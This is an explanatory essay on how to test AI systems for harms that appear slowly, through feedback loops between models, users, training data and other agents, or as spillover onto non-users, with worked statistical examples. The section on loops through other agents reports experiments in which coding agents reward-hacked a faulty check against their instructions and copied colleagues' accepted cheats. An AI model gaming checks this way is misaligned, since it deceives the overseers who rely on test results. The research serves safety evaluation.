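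The company should also measure more than twice, because a straight line fits any two measurements. Results at 4, 8 and 12 weeks can at least suggest whether a large effect is levelling off. The company should keep contacting people in both arms who stop using the product, so that it doesn't have to go back to them later, as the rofecoxib researchers did. Following people after they stop also helps show whether the effect lasts.

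A company doesn't have to delay a release by a year to run a year-long test, because the test can continue after the release. If the first group of users starts three months before everyone else and the company keeps measuring them, they will always be three months ahead. But the model may change during the test. Zhang and colleagues could not tell what Character.AI had changed during their year-long study or how that had affected their results. A company can partly avoid this problem by randomising which users get a feature that stays from one version to the next, such as memory or a warm manner, and keeping each user's assignment the same through every update.

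It can also look for an early marker, a measurement that changes before the harm does and predicts it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint when they use it in place of the outcome they care about. The rofecoxib trial had a possible early marker in its reports of heart failure and fluid in the lungs, which began to differ between the groups at about five months. The rate was 4.6 times as high on the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 to almost 19, and the outside committee had not checked the reports. They were a good reason to examine the patients' hearts more closely, but only weak evidence of how many patients would have a stroke.

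An early marker for chatbots is harder to choose. Separation distress is plausible, and in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues it accompanied a stronger intention to seek AI companionship later. But it has not yet predicted worse health, since relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot raised it without a discernible effect on well-being. The harm may take longer than four weeks to appear, or people may be able to miss a chatbot a little without being worse off.

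Saying goodbye also looked like a marker of attachment, and people who did it reported much more separation distress on average. But many people said goodbye to the coldest version, and about 16% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A company that counted only goodbyes could have mistaken discomfort with a cold model for attachment to it.

A marker that predicts harm in one version of a product may also stop predicting it once the company designs the product to improve that marker. Suppose lonely users tend to report more separation distress, and the company reduces the distress by having the chatbot end each week with a cheerful summary and a reminder of when they can talk again. The distress scores improve, but the users might still spend just as many evenings alone. To find out whether they are less lonely, the company would have to measure loneliness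 itself in at least some of them, for as long as it originally expected the harm to take to appear.

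## Testing when the system's effects come back as its inputs

Following users for a year would still miss one kind of harm. The people who talk to a chatbot this year supply some of the text and ratings that its developer uses to train next year's version. If the chatbot has changed what they write or what they approve of, the next version learns from the change. A trial of a single version can't measure this effect, however long it lasts, because the effect appears only after retraining.

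### Loop gain

Suppose each round of a feedback loop adds a new effect of size a, and a fraction g of the effect already present carries over into the next round. This fraction is the loop gain. A round might be one retraining, one exchange in a conversation, or one handover of work between AI agents. After n rounds the total effect is

a(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) = a(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

If g is between 0 and 1, the total tends to a/(1 − g).

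| Loop gain | Final effect, as a multiple of the first round's | Share of the final effect after one round | Rounds needed to see 90% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 75% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 20% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% | 230 |
| 1 or more | no final level | – | – |

With a gain of 0.9, a one-round test finds a tenth of the final effect. Adding more people to the test gives a better measurement of *a* but no information about *g*. At a gain of exactly 1, the effect grows by *a* every round, and above 1, each increase is larger than the one before. The growth must stop eventually, since a harm can't affect more than 100% of users, but the formula doesn't give the limit.

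Small errors in g matter a lot when g is close to 1. A loop with a gain of 0.95 ends up with twice the effect of a loop with a gain of 0.9.

An ordinary A/B test usually can't measure the gain. Ratings from both groups go into the same training set, so the next version carries the effect to everyone (a form of spillover), and the effect cancels out when the company compares the groups.

### Predictions that change what they predict

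The best-developed theory of such loops is about models that make predictions about people. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bank that estimates how likely a customer is to default on a loan. If the estimate is high, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

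In the usual theory of machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results once people have acted on a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own release produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single case Z. A test before release measures the new model's error on data collected under the old model, which can be quite different from its error after release.

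Companies usually respond to a change in the data by retraining. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model back. Whether repeated retraining reaches such a point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, is how far the data can move for a given change in the model. The smoothness, β, limits how much a change in the data alters the slope of the error, and the convexity, γ, is how sharply the error rises on either side of the best model. Retraining settles if

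ε < γ/β

In a later review, also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that each round then shrinks the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. The loop gain is therefore at most that ratio.

When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 when it predicts less, so with retraining the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The guarantee also requires an error curve with a single, clearly defined lowest point. Large neural networks don't have such a curve, so nobody can use the theorem to certify a chatbot.

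The paper's main worked example is a biased coin, but loans are easier to picture, though the default rates here are unrealistically high. Half the customers have a warning mark on their record. The model predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for marked customers and 50% minus θ for the others. The true rates are 50% plus or minus (μ + εθ), with the same signs. μ is how far each group's rate would be from 50% if the prediction had no effect, and ε is how strongly the prediction affects the true rates. In this example, μ is 0.2 and ε is 0.25.

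Before the bank uses any model, 70% of marked customers default, so training gives θ = 0.2. The bank acts on the model's predictions, and the default rate rises to 75%. Retraining then gives θ = 0.25, the rate rises to 76.25%, and retraining again gives θ = 0.2625. Each value of θ is 0.2 plus a quarter of the previous one, so this is the one-line model with a = 0.2 and g = 0.25. θ tends to μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267.

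At that point the model predicts that 76.7% of marked customers will default, and 76.7% of them do. The model would pass an accuracy check, although its predictions have raised the rate from 70%. The rate for unmarked customers has fallen from 30% to 23.3%, so the overall default rate is still 50% and wouldn't reveal the change either. To find the harm, the bank would have to compare each group's rate with what it was before the bank used the model.

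The model with the lowest error after release is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4, not the stable model. It predicts that 90% of marked customers will default, when 80% do. Its predicted rates are too extreme, but its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A bank that chose between the two models only by their accuracy after release would choose the one that causes more marked customers to default.

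They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company collects at one can't show that another model would be better. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, make the same contrast in practical terms. A company can check that a model is stable by retraining it once and seeing whether it changes. To check that it is the best available, the company would have to know how people would respond to every other model it could have released.

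Kehrenberg and colleagues sort problems by how much the developer knows about how people respond to the model. If the developer knows enough to simulate the response, they can retrain the model many times before anyone uses it. Otherwise, they have to estimate the response from samples, and errors in the estimate carry over into the result. Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic theory assumes people react to each model as if it were the first, which is doubtful for customers whom a bank has already turned down twice.

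*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and lists several kinds of loop. In the loan example, the prediction changes the outcome. In other cases it changes who appears in the data, as when a group that a model serves badly stops using it and gradually disappears from the training set. People may also change their details to get a better score. Fybish and Susnjak cite an argument that loops may produce no visible effect until a model has been in use for some time.

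### Outcomes that an intervention hides

Fybish and Susnjak use two hospital models to show how acting on a prediction can destroy the evidence needed to check it. One predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted, so staff can give them extra follow-up care. The other predicts which patients will die, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

Suppose the first model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 40% chance of returning without follow-up care, and the care halves that chance. Two hundred come back instead of 400. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes would conclude that the model overstates the risk by a factor of two, even though the follow-up care caused the difference. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, similar patients get a score of 20%. That may be too low to qualify for follow-up, in which case they lose the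 benefit of the care and 40% of them return.

The mortality model can fail in the opposite direction. It might give 100 patients a 90% chance of death when 40 of them would survive with full treatment. If the doctors withdraw treatment from all 100 and nearly all of them die, the model will look accurate or even slightly optimistic, and the hospital's records won't show that 40 of the patients could have lived.

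One remedy is to run the model silently first, recording its predictions without showing them to the staff. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, who in 1954 distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. A silent run measures the model's accuracy, but not the effects of doctors acting on its scores.

To measure that, the hospital needs a comparison group. If it can afford follow-up for only half the high-risk patients, it can choose that half at random and learn both how accurate the scores are and how much the follow-up helps. Withdrawing life-saving treatment at random would be indefensible, but a hospital could show the scores to some doctors and not others. A lender has a similar problem because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It can approve a small random sample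 of them to find out, accepting some losses.

### Loops through users

In a conversation with a chatbot, each message becomes part of the input for the next. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) simulated this loop with three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch and whose initial level of paranoia varied. The second played the chatbot in one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The third rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

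In 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message, with a coefficient of 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user. Calculating the loop gain also requires knowing how much paranoia persists from one message to the same speaker's next. In a simplified loop where both sides have the same persistence p, the gain is p plus the square root of 0.45 × 0.37, or about p + 0.41. With a persistence of 0.5, the gain is 0.91 and the paranoia levels off. With 0.6, the gain is 1.01 and the paranoia keeps rising until it nears the top of the scale.

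The study provides evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapted to a simulated paranoid user in ways that could be unhelpful. It is much weaker evidence about people, since none took part and the same model played both speakers and the judge. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that such reports can't easily establish cause, and that nobody knows how common the pattern is.

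Retraining can create a slower loop, as when OpenAI trained its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that such a loop could lock a whole population into a false belief. In its mathematical model, many people try to estimate the same quantity. Each makes private observations and consults an AI, which forms its own estimate from what the people believe. The people treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer partly reflects their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice and become more confident. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and they count the evidence again the next time they consult it.

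If the AI gives each person's opinion a weight λ₁, each person gives the AI's opinion a weight λ₂, and there are N − 1 people, the gain of one trip round the loop is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

Below 1, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but above 1 the group becomes certain of something false, and new observations arrive too slowly to correct it. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 in each direction are enough to exceed 1.

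A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users won't necessarily create an amplifying loop, because people tend to trust each opinion less as a group gets larger, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the AI averages its users' opinions, λ₁ is one divided by the number of users, and the gain is λ₂. The loop then amplifies only if people trust the AI more than their own judgement. Fact-checking, and any knowledge the AI has that doesn't come from its users, would also help limit amplification.

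Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people, who started with real opinions from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's views. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the range. Some convergence was almost inevitable, because the researchers set the level of trust in advance and gave the simulated people no new evidence about the world. It was less obvious that the group would move to an extreme instead of the middle.

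Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, from about 167,000 users over a year, and measured the variety of ideas in the users' messages. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over the year among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. If AI caused a general narrowing of ideas, variety should have fallen in both sets of messages. They suggest that the rise may come from people finding more uses for the models.

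Qiu and colleagues also looked for sudden changes when OpenAI replaced a model with a newer version, since each new version had presumably learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three replacements. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed the same way, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. Even a firm result would only describe what people typed into a chatbot, and someone can ask about fewer subjects while holding as many opinions as before.

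### Loops through data

A developer can create a loop without changing anybody's mind, by training new models on text that older models wrote. The new models can perform worse as a result, which is called model collapse. Qiu and colleagues cite work on it by Shumailov and others.

A model trained on another model's output can lose rare kinds of text by chance. Suppose one document in 1,000 is in a regional dialect, and a model reproduces that proportion perfectly. If the developer trains the next model on 1,000 documents written by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them is in the dialect. In that case, the next model won't learn the dialect, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output. With 10,000 documents, the chance of losing the dialect in one round is only about one in 22,000, but rarer kinds of text could still be lost. A test of average quality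 could easily miss the loss, because common kinds of text survive.

Fresh human text makes such losses temporary. If 100 of the 1,000 training documents come from people, a lost dialect has about a 10% chance of returning in each round. Human text also lowers the loop gain. An error that grows by 5% each time a model trains entirely on the previous model's output has a gain of 1.05. If half the text comes from people and doesn't contain the error, the gain falls to about 0.53, and the error levels off at about twice its first-round size. If only a tenth comes from people, the gain is 0.945, and the error levels off at about 18 times its first-round size. This calculation assumes that the human text is independent of the model, which is harder to ensure once people write with a chatbot's help.

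Police forces were using predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will happen, long before chatbots were common. Perdomo and colleagues mention that such forecasts influence where police go, which may deter crime. That would make a forecast less accurate. But patrols also record crimes that would otherwise go unrecorded, which raises the number of crimes in the data.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but by chance one has 60% of the recorded offences. If police allocate patrols in proportion to recorded crime, and record crime in proportion to patrols, that district gets 60% of the patrols and again produces 60% of the records. The loop gain is exactly 1, so the initial imbalance persists. If police instead send every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, that district soon has all the recorded crime.

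If half the records come from residents' calls, which don't depend on patrols, the gain is 0.5, and the first district's share falls from 60% to 55%, then to 52.5%, and eventually back to 50%. In all three cases, the software would pass a test that checked only whether officers found crime where it sent them, since both districts have crime. A better test would compare the forecasts with something the patrols don't influence, such as residents' survey answers about whether they have been victims of crime.

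### Loops through other agents

Companies increasingly have AI agents work in teams and build on one another's output, so one agent can copy another's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty check, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade them to write code aimed at passing that check. An honest agent could fail the check or report it.

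Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of what their colleagues had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Examples of cheating explain only part of the jump from 7% to 94%. The team instructions also stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence by itself led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. In a later experiment where agents had this information, the same model cheated 44% of the time when the record contained no cheats and 96% of the time when it contained one accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

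Rejecting the cheats helped less than one might expect, because other agents can still see the method in a rejected cheat. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and no work was labelled "accepted". One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the same network can spread cheating on one task and not on another.

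Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, have a formula that helps explain such differences. While cheating is still rare, its share of the accepted work is multiplied in each round by

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of colleagues' programs that an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is its success rate when none of them is. R is the loop gain for cheating. With five programs and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, R is 0.63 if the agents succeed at 80% of their tasks, so the cheating dies out. On harder tasks, where they succeed 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the cheating spreads. Honest successes make cheats a smaller share of the programs that agents see. A company that tests its agents on easy tasks may therefore see cheating disappear and wrongly conclude that it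 always will.

Opinions can spread in the same way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed each agent in a group of 50 the others' opinions and asked it to choose between two positions. They did this with nine models and 100 pairs of positions. An agent's probability of choosing the first position closely followed

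½[1 + tanh(c(m + b))]

where m is that position's lead in the group, from −1 to 1, c is the strength of conformity, and b is the model's own bias. Without any bias, c is the loop gain for a small lead. If c is 2 and everyone updates at once, a lead of 10 percentage points becomes about 20, then 38, and the group ends up nearly unanimous. If c is below 1 the lead fades.

When agents have a bias, a strong enough majority can hold a group at a position it would not reach from an even start. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, though the position need not be harmful. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, this was possible for more than 60% of the pairs. In one simulation, they added 35 agents that never changed position to a group of 50, then removed them, and the group kept the new position. A test that began after the removal would show a stable majority but not its cause. But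 the agents had no memory and exchanged no arguments, so real teams may behave differently.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another and how much the board brought together agents that were already misbehaving.

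### Loops that reduce harm

Many loops make a harm smaller. If a navigation app sends too many drivers down a side road, the road fills up, the app predicts a longer trip on it, and some drivers go back to the main road. The loop gain, g, is then negative. If g is −0.5, the final effect is two-thirds of the first round's, so a one-round test would overstate the harm. If g is below −1, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and traffic swings from one road to the other.

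Honest agents can also weaken a feedback loop. In Vaid's networks, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds when honest colleagues posted warnings about the faulty check, compared with 30% when those colleagues stayed silent. Timing mattered in the smaller teams. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others. These ideas spread, but harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. They judge the risk real but currently limited. A company that tests for this kind of spread should give its test agents the same warnings as its real ones, since without them the test could show ideas spreading widely when they wouldn't in use.

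### Tests that suit loops

The most direct test is to let the feedback loop run. A bank can release a model in one region, collect the resulting data, retrain the model on only that data, and repeat. A second region, where the bank keeps using its old rules, shows what would have happened without the model. The bank has to keep the two regions' data separate, or the first region's effects will gradually reach the second.

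Three rounds are enough in principle to estimate the gain. If the total effects after three successive rounds are x₁, x₂ and x₃, then

g = (x₃ − x₂)/(x₂ − x₁)

In the loan example, the gain g is (0.2625 − 0.25)/(0.25 − 0.2), or 0.25, and the bank could use it to calculate the final level of 0.267 without waiting for it. Real measurements have errors, which the division magnifies. Suppose the true gain is 0.9 and the standard error of each measurement is a tenth of the first round's effect. The 95% interval for g then runs from about 0.4 to 1.4, so the final effect could be less than twice the first round's or have no limit. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on either side would take about 100 times as much data per round.

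Running more rounds helps, particularly because it shows whether the increases are getting larger or smaller. The rise from 11% to 30% in Vaid's networks fits a gain of about 1.4 if the cheating simply multiplied. It fits a gain of about 0.75 equally well if the planted cheater and the faulty check prompted the same amount of new cheating in every round. The figures for the two middle rounds would be about 15% and 21% in the first case, and about 19% and 25% in the second.

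Where real rounds are slow or dangerous, developers can simulate the loop, with one model playing the user and another the chatbot. They need to check the simulated users against real people. If the simulated users change their minds twice as easily, the simulation might give a gain of 1.2 when the true figure is 0.6, and so predict runaway growth when the real loop would settle. To check, a developer could use the simulation to predict something that a short study can measure safely, such as how much more certain people become about a minor workplace disagreement after ten messages, and then run that study.

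Agents are easier to test because a developer can run the real system in groups. Vaid recommends that safety evaluations let agents see other agents' graded work. A simpler first step is to show a single agent no examples of cheating, then one, then several, and record how often it cheats each time. De Marzo and colleagues used such response curves to predict which groups would keep a position that went against their bias, and the predictions matched their simulations well. The developer should still run some full groups, on hard tasks as well as easy ones, because a single agent's curve doesn't capture the effects of the warnings and arguments that agents send one another.

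If a company retrains a chatbot every three months, 22 rounds would take five and a half years. No company will wait that long before a release, so it has to work from a rough estimate of the gain and keep the gain well below 1. It can do so by using ratings from people who haven't used the product, setting aside text written before the first version, and limiting how much of each training set comes from the model's own users.

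## Testing for harms that reach people outside the test group

Besides retraining, a system can affect people who never used it through the classrooms, job markets and published work they share with users. An ordinary randomised trial is poorly suited to measuring these effects because it assumes what statisticians call no interference, meaning that giving the system to one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome. If the system affects the comparison group too, that group no longer shows what would have happened to the users without the system.

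Suppose a school gives a homework chatbot to a random half of its pupils. Teachers can no longer tell whether a pupil or the chatbot wrote an essay, so they stop setting essays, and the average writing score falls from 70 to 65 in both groups. The trial therefore shows no difference between them. The school might notice the fall from 70, but it couldn't tell from its own scores whether the chatbot or a harder exam caused it.

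Spillover can also make a useless product look good. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them use an AI program to polish their applications. If 60 users and 40 non-users get jobs, the program seems to raise the chance of a job by 20 percentage points. But the users gained only by taking jobs that people in the comparison group would otherwise have got. If all 200 people used the program, there would still be only 100 jobs, so the average chance of getting one would stay at 50%.

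### The precedent of antibiotic resistance

An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, which leaves resistant ones more room to multiply and spread. A trial can therefore correctly show that a drug is safe and effective for each patient who takes it, even if wide use makes it fail for patients who fall ill years later.

The trial is also far too small to produce the harm. Suppose a million courses of a drug raise the share of resistant infections by one percentage point. A trial that treats 500 people would raise it by 0.0005 points, and patients in both arms would be exposed to the same bacteria. If doctors then prescribe a million courses a year, the drug will fail in an extra 10% of infections after ten years. Following the original 500 patients for those ten years would show little of this harm, because most of it is to other people.

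Hospitals detect antibiotic resistance by having laboratories test bacteria from many patients and track how often each drug still works. The school could similarly count how many essays its teachers assign.

### Better individual work, less varied collective work

Variety is one shared resource that AI might damage. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, describes a worry called algorithmic monoculture, in which many people adopt the same algorithm because it is better for each of them, but the overall result gets worse. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, independently. Only one good applicant in 1,000 is rejected by all three. If the employers all switch to the same algorithm, which wrongly rejects 8%, each makes fewer mistakes, but all three now reject the same 8% of good applicants. An employer that tested the algorithm on its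 own applicants would see its error rate fall, but not the increase in good applicants rejected by all three employers.

Most experiments on this question concern creative work. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, pooled six comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that people working with AI produced less varied ideas, by about 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but with so few comparisons the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

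The newest experiment looks at what happens as more people use the same AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, collected very short stories and creative scientific hypotheses, with 50 answers for each task and each way of working. They define the variety of a pool as the average difference between two answers picked at random. If a share x of people use the AI, the variety is

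(1 − x)²H + x²U + 2x(1 − x)M

H is the average difference between two non-users' answers, U is the average difference between two users' answers, and M is the average difference between a user's answer and a non-user's.

With invented values of 0.6 for H and M and 0.4 for U, full adoption lowers variety from 0.6 to 0.4. At 10% adoption, variety is still 0.598, because only one pair in a hundred consists of two users. A pilot with a tenth of the population would therefore show just 1% of the loss at full adoption. A company can avoid underestimating the loss by comparing the pilot users' answers with one another, which measures U directly.

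Nguyen and colleagues found that quality generally rose and variety fell as a larger share of people used AI. Both changes were largest when people copied the AI's answer. Variety fell less when people edited an AI draft or had the AI finish their own. When the AI supplied only ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories slightly less varied. Using five different models with assorted personas also preserved more variety in most cases. With this mix, variety was sometimes highest at partial adoption, so a pilot could show a gain in variety that shrinks as adoption grows.

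The researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from people who had worked separately. Real users might react to one another, for instance by trying harder to stand out once everyone's stories sound alike. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether rewarding originality has that effect. They ran two preregistered randomised trials, one with 200 people writing short stories and one with 400 writing pitches for a camera. Final texts written with AI were significantly more alike than those written without it on 19 of 28 tests. Rewarding originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of seven measures, though not as varied as pitches by people working alone. The effect on stories was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

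Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. When an AI suggested the metaphors, independent raters scored individual writers' work higher, but the metaphors became more alike across writers. When people thought of their own metaphors and the AI helped only with the explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those written without AI, though the explanations drifted towards a common style.

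This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that AI ideas did little to reduce variety, but the difference in tasks may explain it. A metaphor is nearly all idea, so a writer who accepts a suggested one has little left to add, whereas someone who accepts a story idea still has to write the story.

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 volunteers examples of unusual uses for an object such as a tyre, then asked them to think of their own. The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so each condition developed separately. Where many of the examples came from ChatGPT, ideas became more varied and did so faster, which is the opposite of the usual effect. The individual ideas were no more creative. The result may differ because these volunteers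 only read AI ideas among other examples and did not work with a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), deliberately varied AI personas also caused no loss of variety.

### Sameness outside the laboratory

The pattern is weaker in real work than in most of the experiments. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the programs became more alike in wording but not in their approach to the problems. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a random seed (an arbitrary number that makes random choices repeatable) used 42. Burtch suggests that people still choose the method themselves and leave details like the seed to the AI.

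Some evidence weakens this reassuring reading. In contests where more of the code comments looked AI-written, approaches were slightly more alike on one of Burtch's two measures, though the increase was only about half as large as the increase for wording. Kaggle also rewards people for beating one another, which gives them a reason to try different methods.

Studies of scientific writing also give mixed results. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary widened, but papers from 2021 to 2025 shared about a tenth more four-word phrases than papers from the previous decade. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that a program's accuracy at identifying scientists' native languages from their English fell over time. The largest drop came before chatbots, around the arrival of neural machine translation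 in 2016, and the later drop was not statistically significant. A researcher who compared only the years just before and after ChatGPT's release could easily attribute an older trend to it.

The largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and identified about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older machine-learning methods. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI papers covered a 4.6% narrower range of topics than other papers and were followed by 22% less engagement among scientists. The narrowing seems to occur because AI work concentrates where data are plentiful.

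These figures compare two kinds of paper, and AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced work on other topics, and they may have added to that work instead. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI was associated with greater novelty. Both findings can be true, because many papers on the same topic, such as proteins, can each be novel.

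### Designs that can measure spillover

To measure spillover, researchers have to randomise groups large enough to contain it. Suppose everyone in a region scores 50 on some scale without a chatbot. The chatbot raises each user's score by two points, but lowers everyone's score by up to five points, in proportion to the share of people in the region who use it.

| Share of people using it | Users' average | Non-users' average | Difference | Whole region's average |
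|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| 25% | 50.75 | 48.75 | 2 | 49.25 |
| 50% | 49.5 | 47.5 | 2 | 48.5 |
| 75% | 48.25 | 46.25 | 2 | 47.75 |
| 100% | 47 | – | – | 47 |

An ordinary trial in any of the three middle regions would show a benefit of two points. That result would be correct, since each person does better by using the chatbot, but full adoption leaves everyone three points worse off than if nobody had it.

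A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole schools, firms or regions to have the system or not. Here it would compare 47 with 50 and find the loss. The trial needs a much larger sample because pupils at the same school resemble one another, as prompts written from one template do. The number of pupils has to be multiplied by the same factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils tested per school and ρ is the correlation between them.

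To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a trial that randomises individual pupils needs about 400 in each arm. If it randomises schools instead and tests 200 pupils in each, it needs about 8,400 pupils in 42 schools per arm, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between results from pupils in the same school. Testing 20 pupils per school reduces this to 1,160 pupils per arm but requires 58 schools. The trial needs at least 40 schools per arm however many pupils it tests in each.

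If the spillover crosses school boundaries, as it would in a job market, researchers have to randomise whole regions, and a country may have only ten suitable regions. With five regions in each arm and a correlation of just 0.02 between the outcomes of people in the same region, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is about a quarter of a standard deviation, even if they surveyed every inhabitant.

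Researchers can also vary the share of users, as in the table, by randomly assigning each region a share and then randomly choosing its users. Comparing non-users across regions isolates the spillover, and comparing several shares can show whether the harm grows steadily or jumps at some threshold. This takes even more regions, because telling a 25% share from a 50% share means detecting a quarter of the full effect, which requires sixteen times as many regions for each share as detecting the full effect.

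A staggered release gives every group the system eventually, but in random order. Suppose 40 schools start in four batches of ten, one batch each term. The schools still waiting are the comparison group, which helps separate the system's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. But the comparison ends when the last batch starts, after three terms. If the harm takes two years to appear, this trial will miss it. AI companies already release products in stages, so they would mainly need to choose the order at random, instead of starting with the keenest customers, and leave enough time between batches.

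### When no untouched group remains

All of these designs need a place the system hasn't reached, and for chatbots in general there may be none. A company can still withhold a new feature from some regions and measure that feature's effect, but people there will go on using other chatbots and reading AI-written text. Even the participants who wrote without AI in the recent experiments had probably read plenty of AI-written text. To measure the effect of chatbots in general, researchers can only compare the present with the past, where they might mistake older trends for effects of AI, or compare people who use AI more with people who use it less, who differ in other ways too. A company that expects a shared harm should measure the shared good it might damage before release, since nobody can collect that baseline later.

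Even enormous amounts of data from people using a system may not make up for the lack of a controlled comparison. *No Free Delivery Service* (Nickel, 2024) argues that such data often can't show whether a model works for everyone. Developers normally check a model on data they held back from training, which works if those data are a random sample of the cases they care about. Passively collected data are not a random sample, because people choose what to rate, post or click on, and a few people and items account for most of the records.

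Nickel's main example is a program that recommends films. Its data form a table with a row for each person, a column for each film and a rating in every cell, most of them unknown. The rank of the table, k, is roughly the number of separate dimensions of taste needed to explain it. Working out one person's tastes takes at least k ratings, just as solving for k unknowns takes k equations. Those ratings must also be of films that enough other well-documented people have rated. If some people or films don't meet these conditions, many tables fit the known ratings perfectly but differ in the rest. Nickel proves that, if nothing is known about the true table except its maximum rank, no method of estimating the error from the known ratings is then reliable for the table as a whole. This includes methods designed to correct for biased samples.

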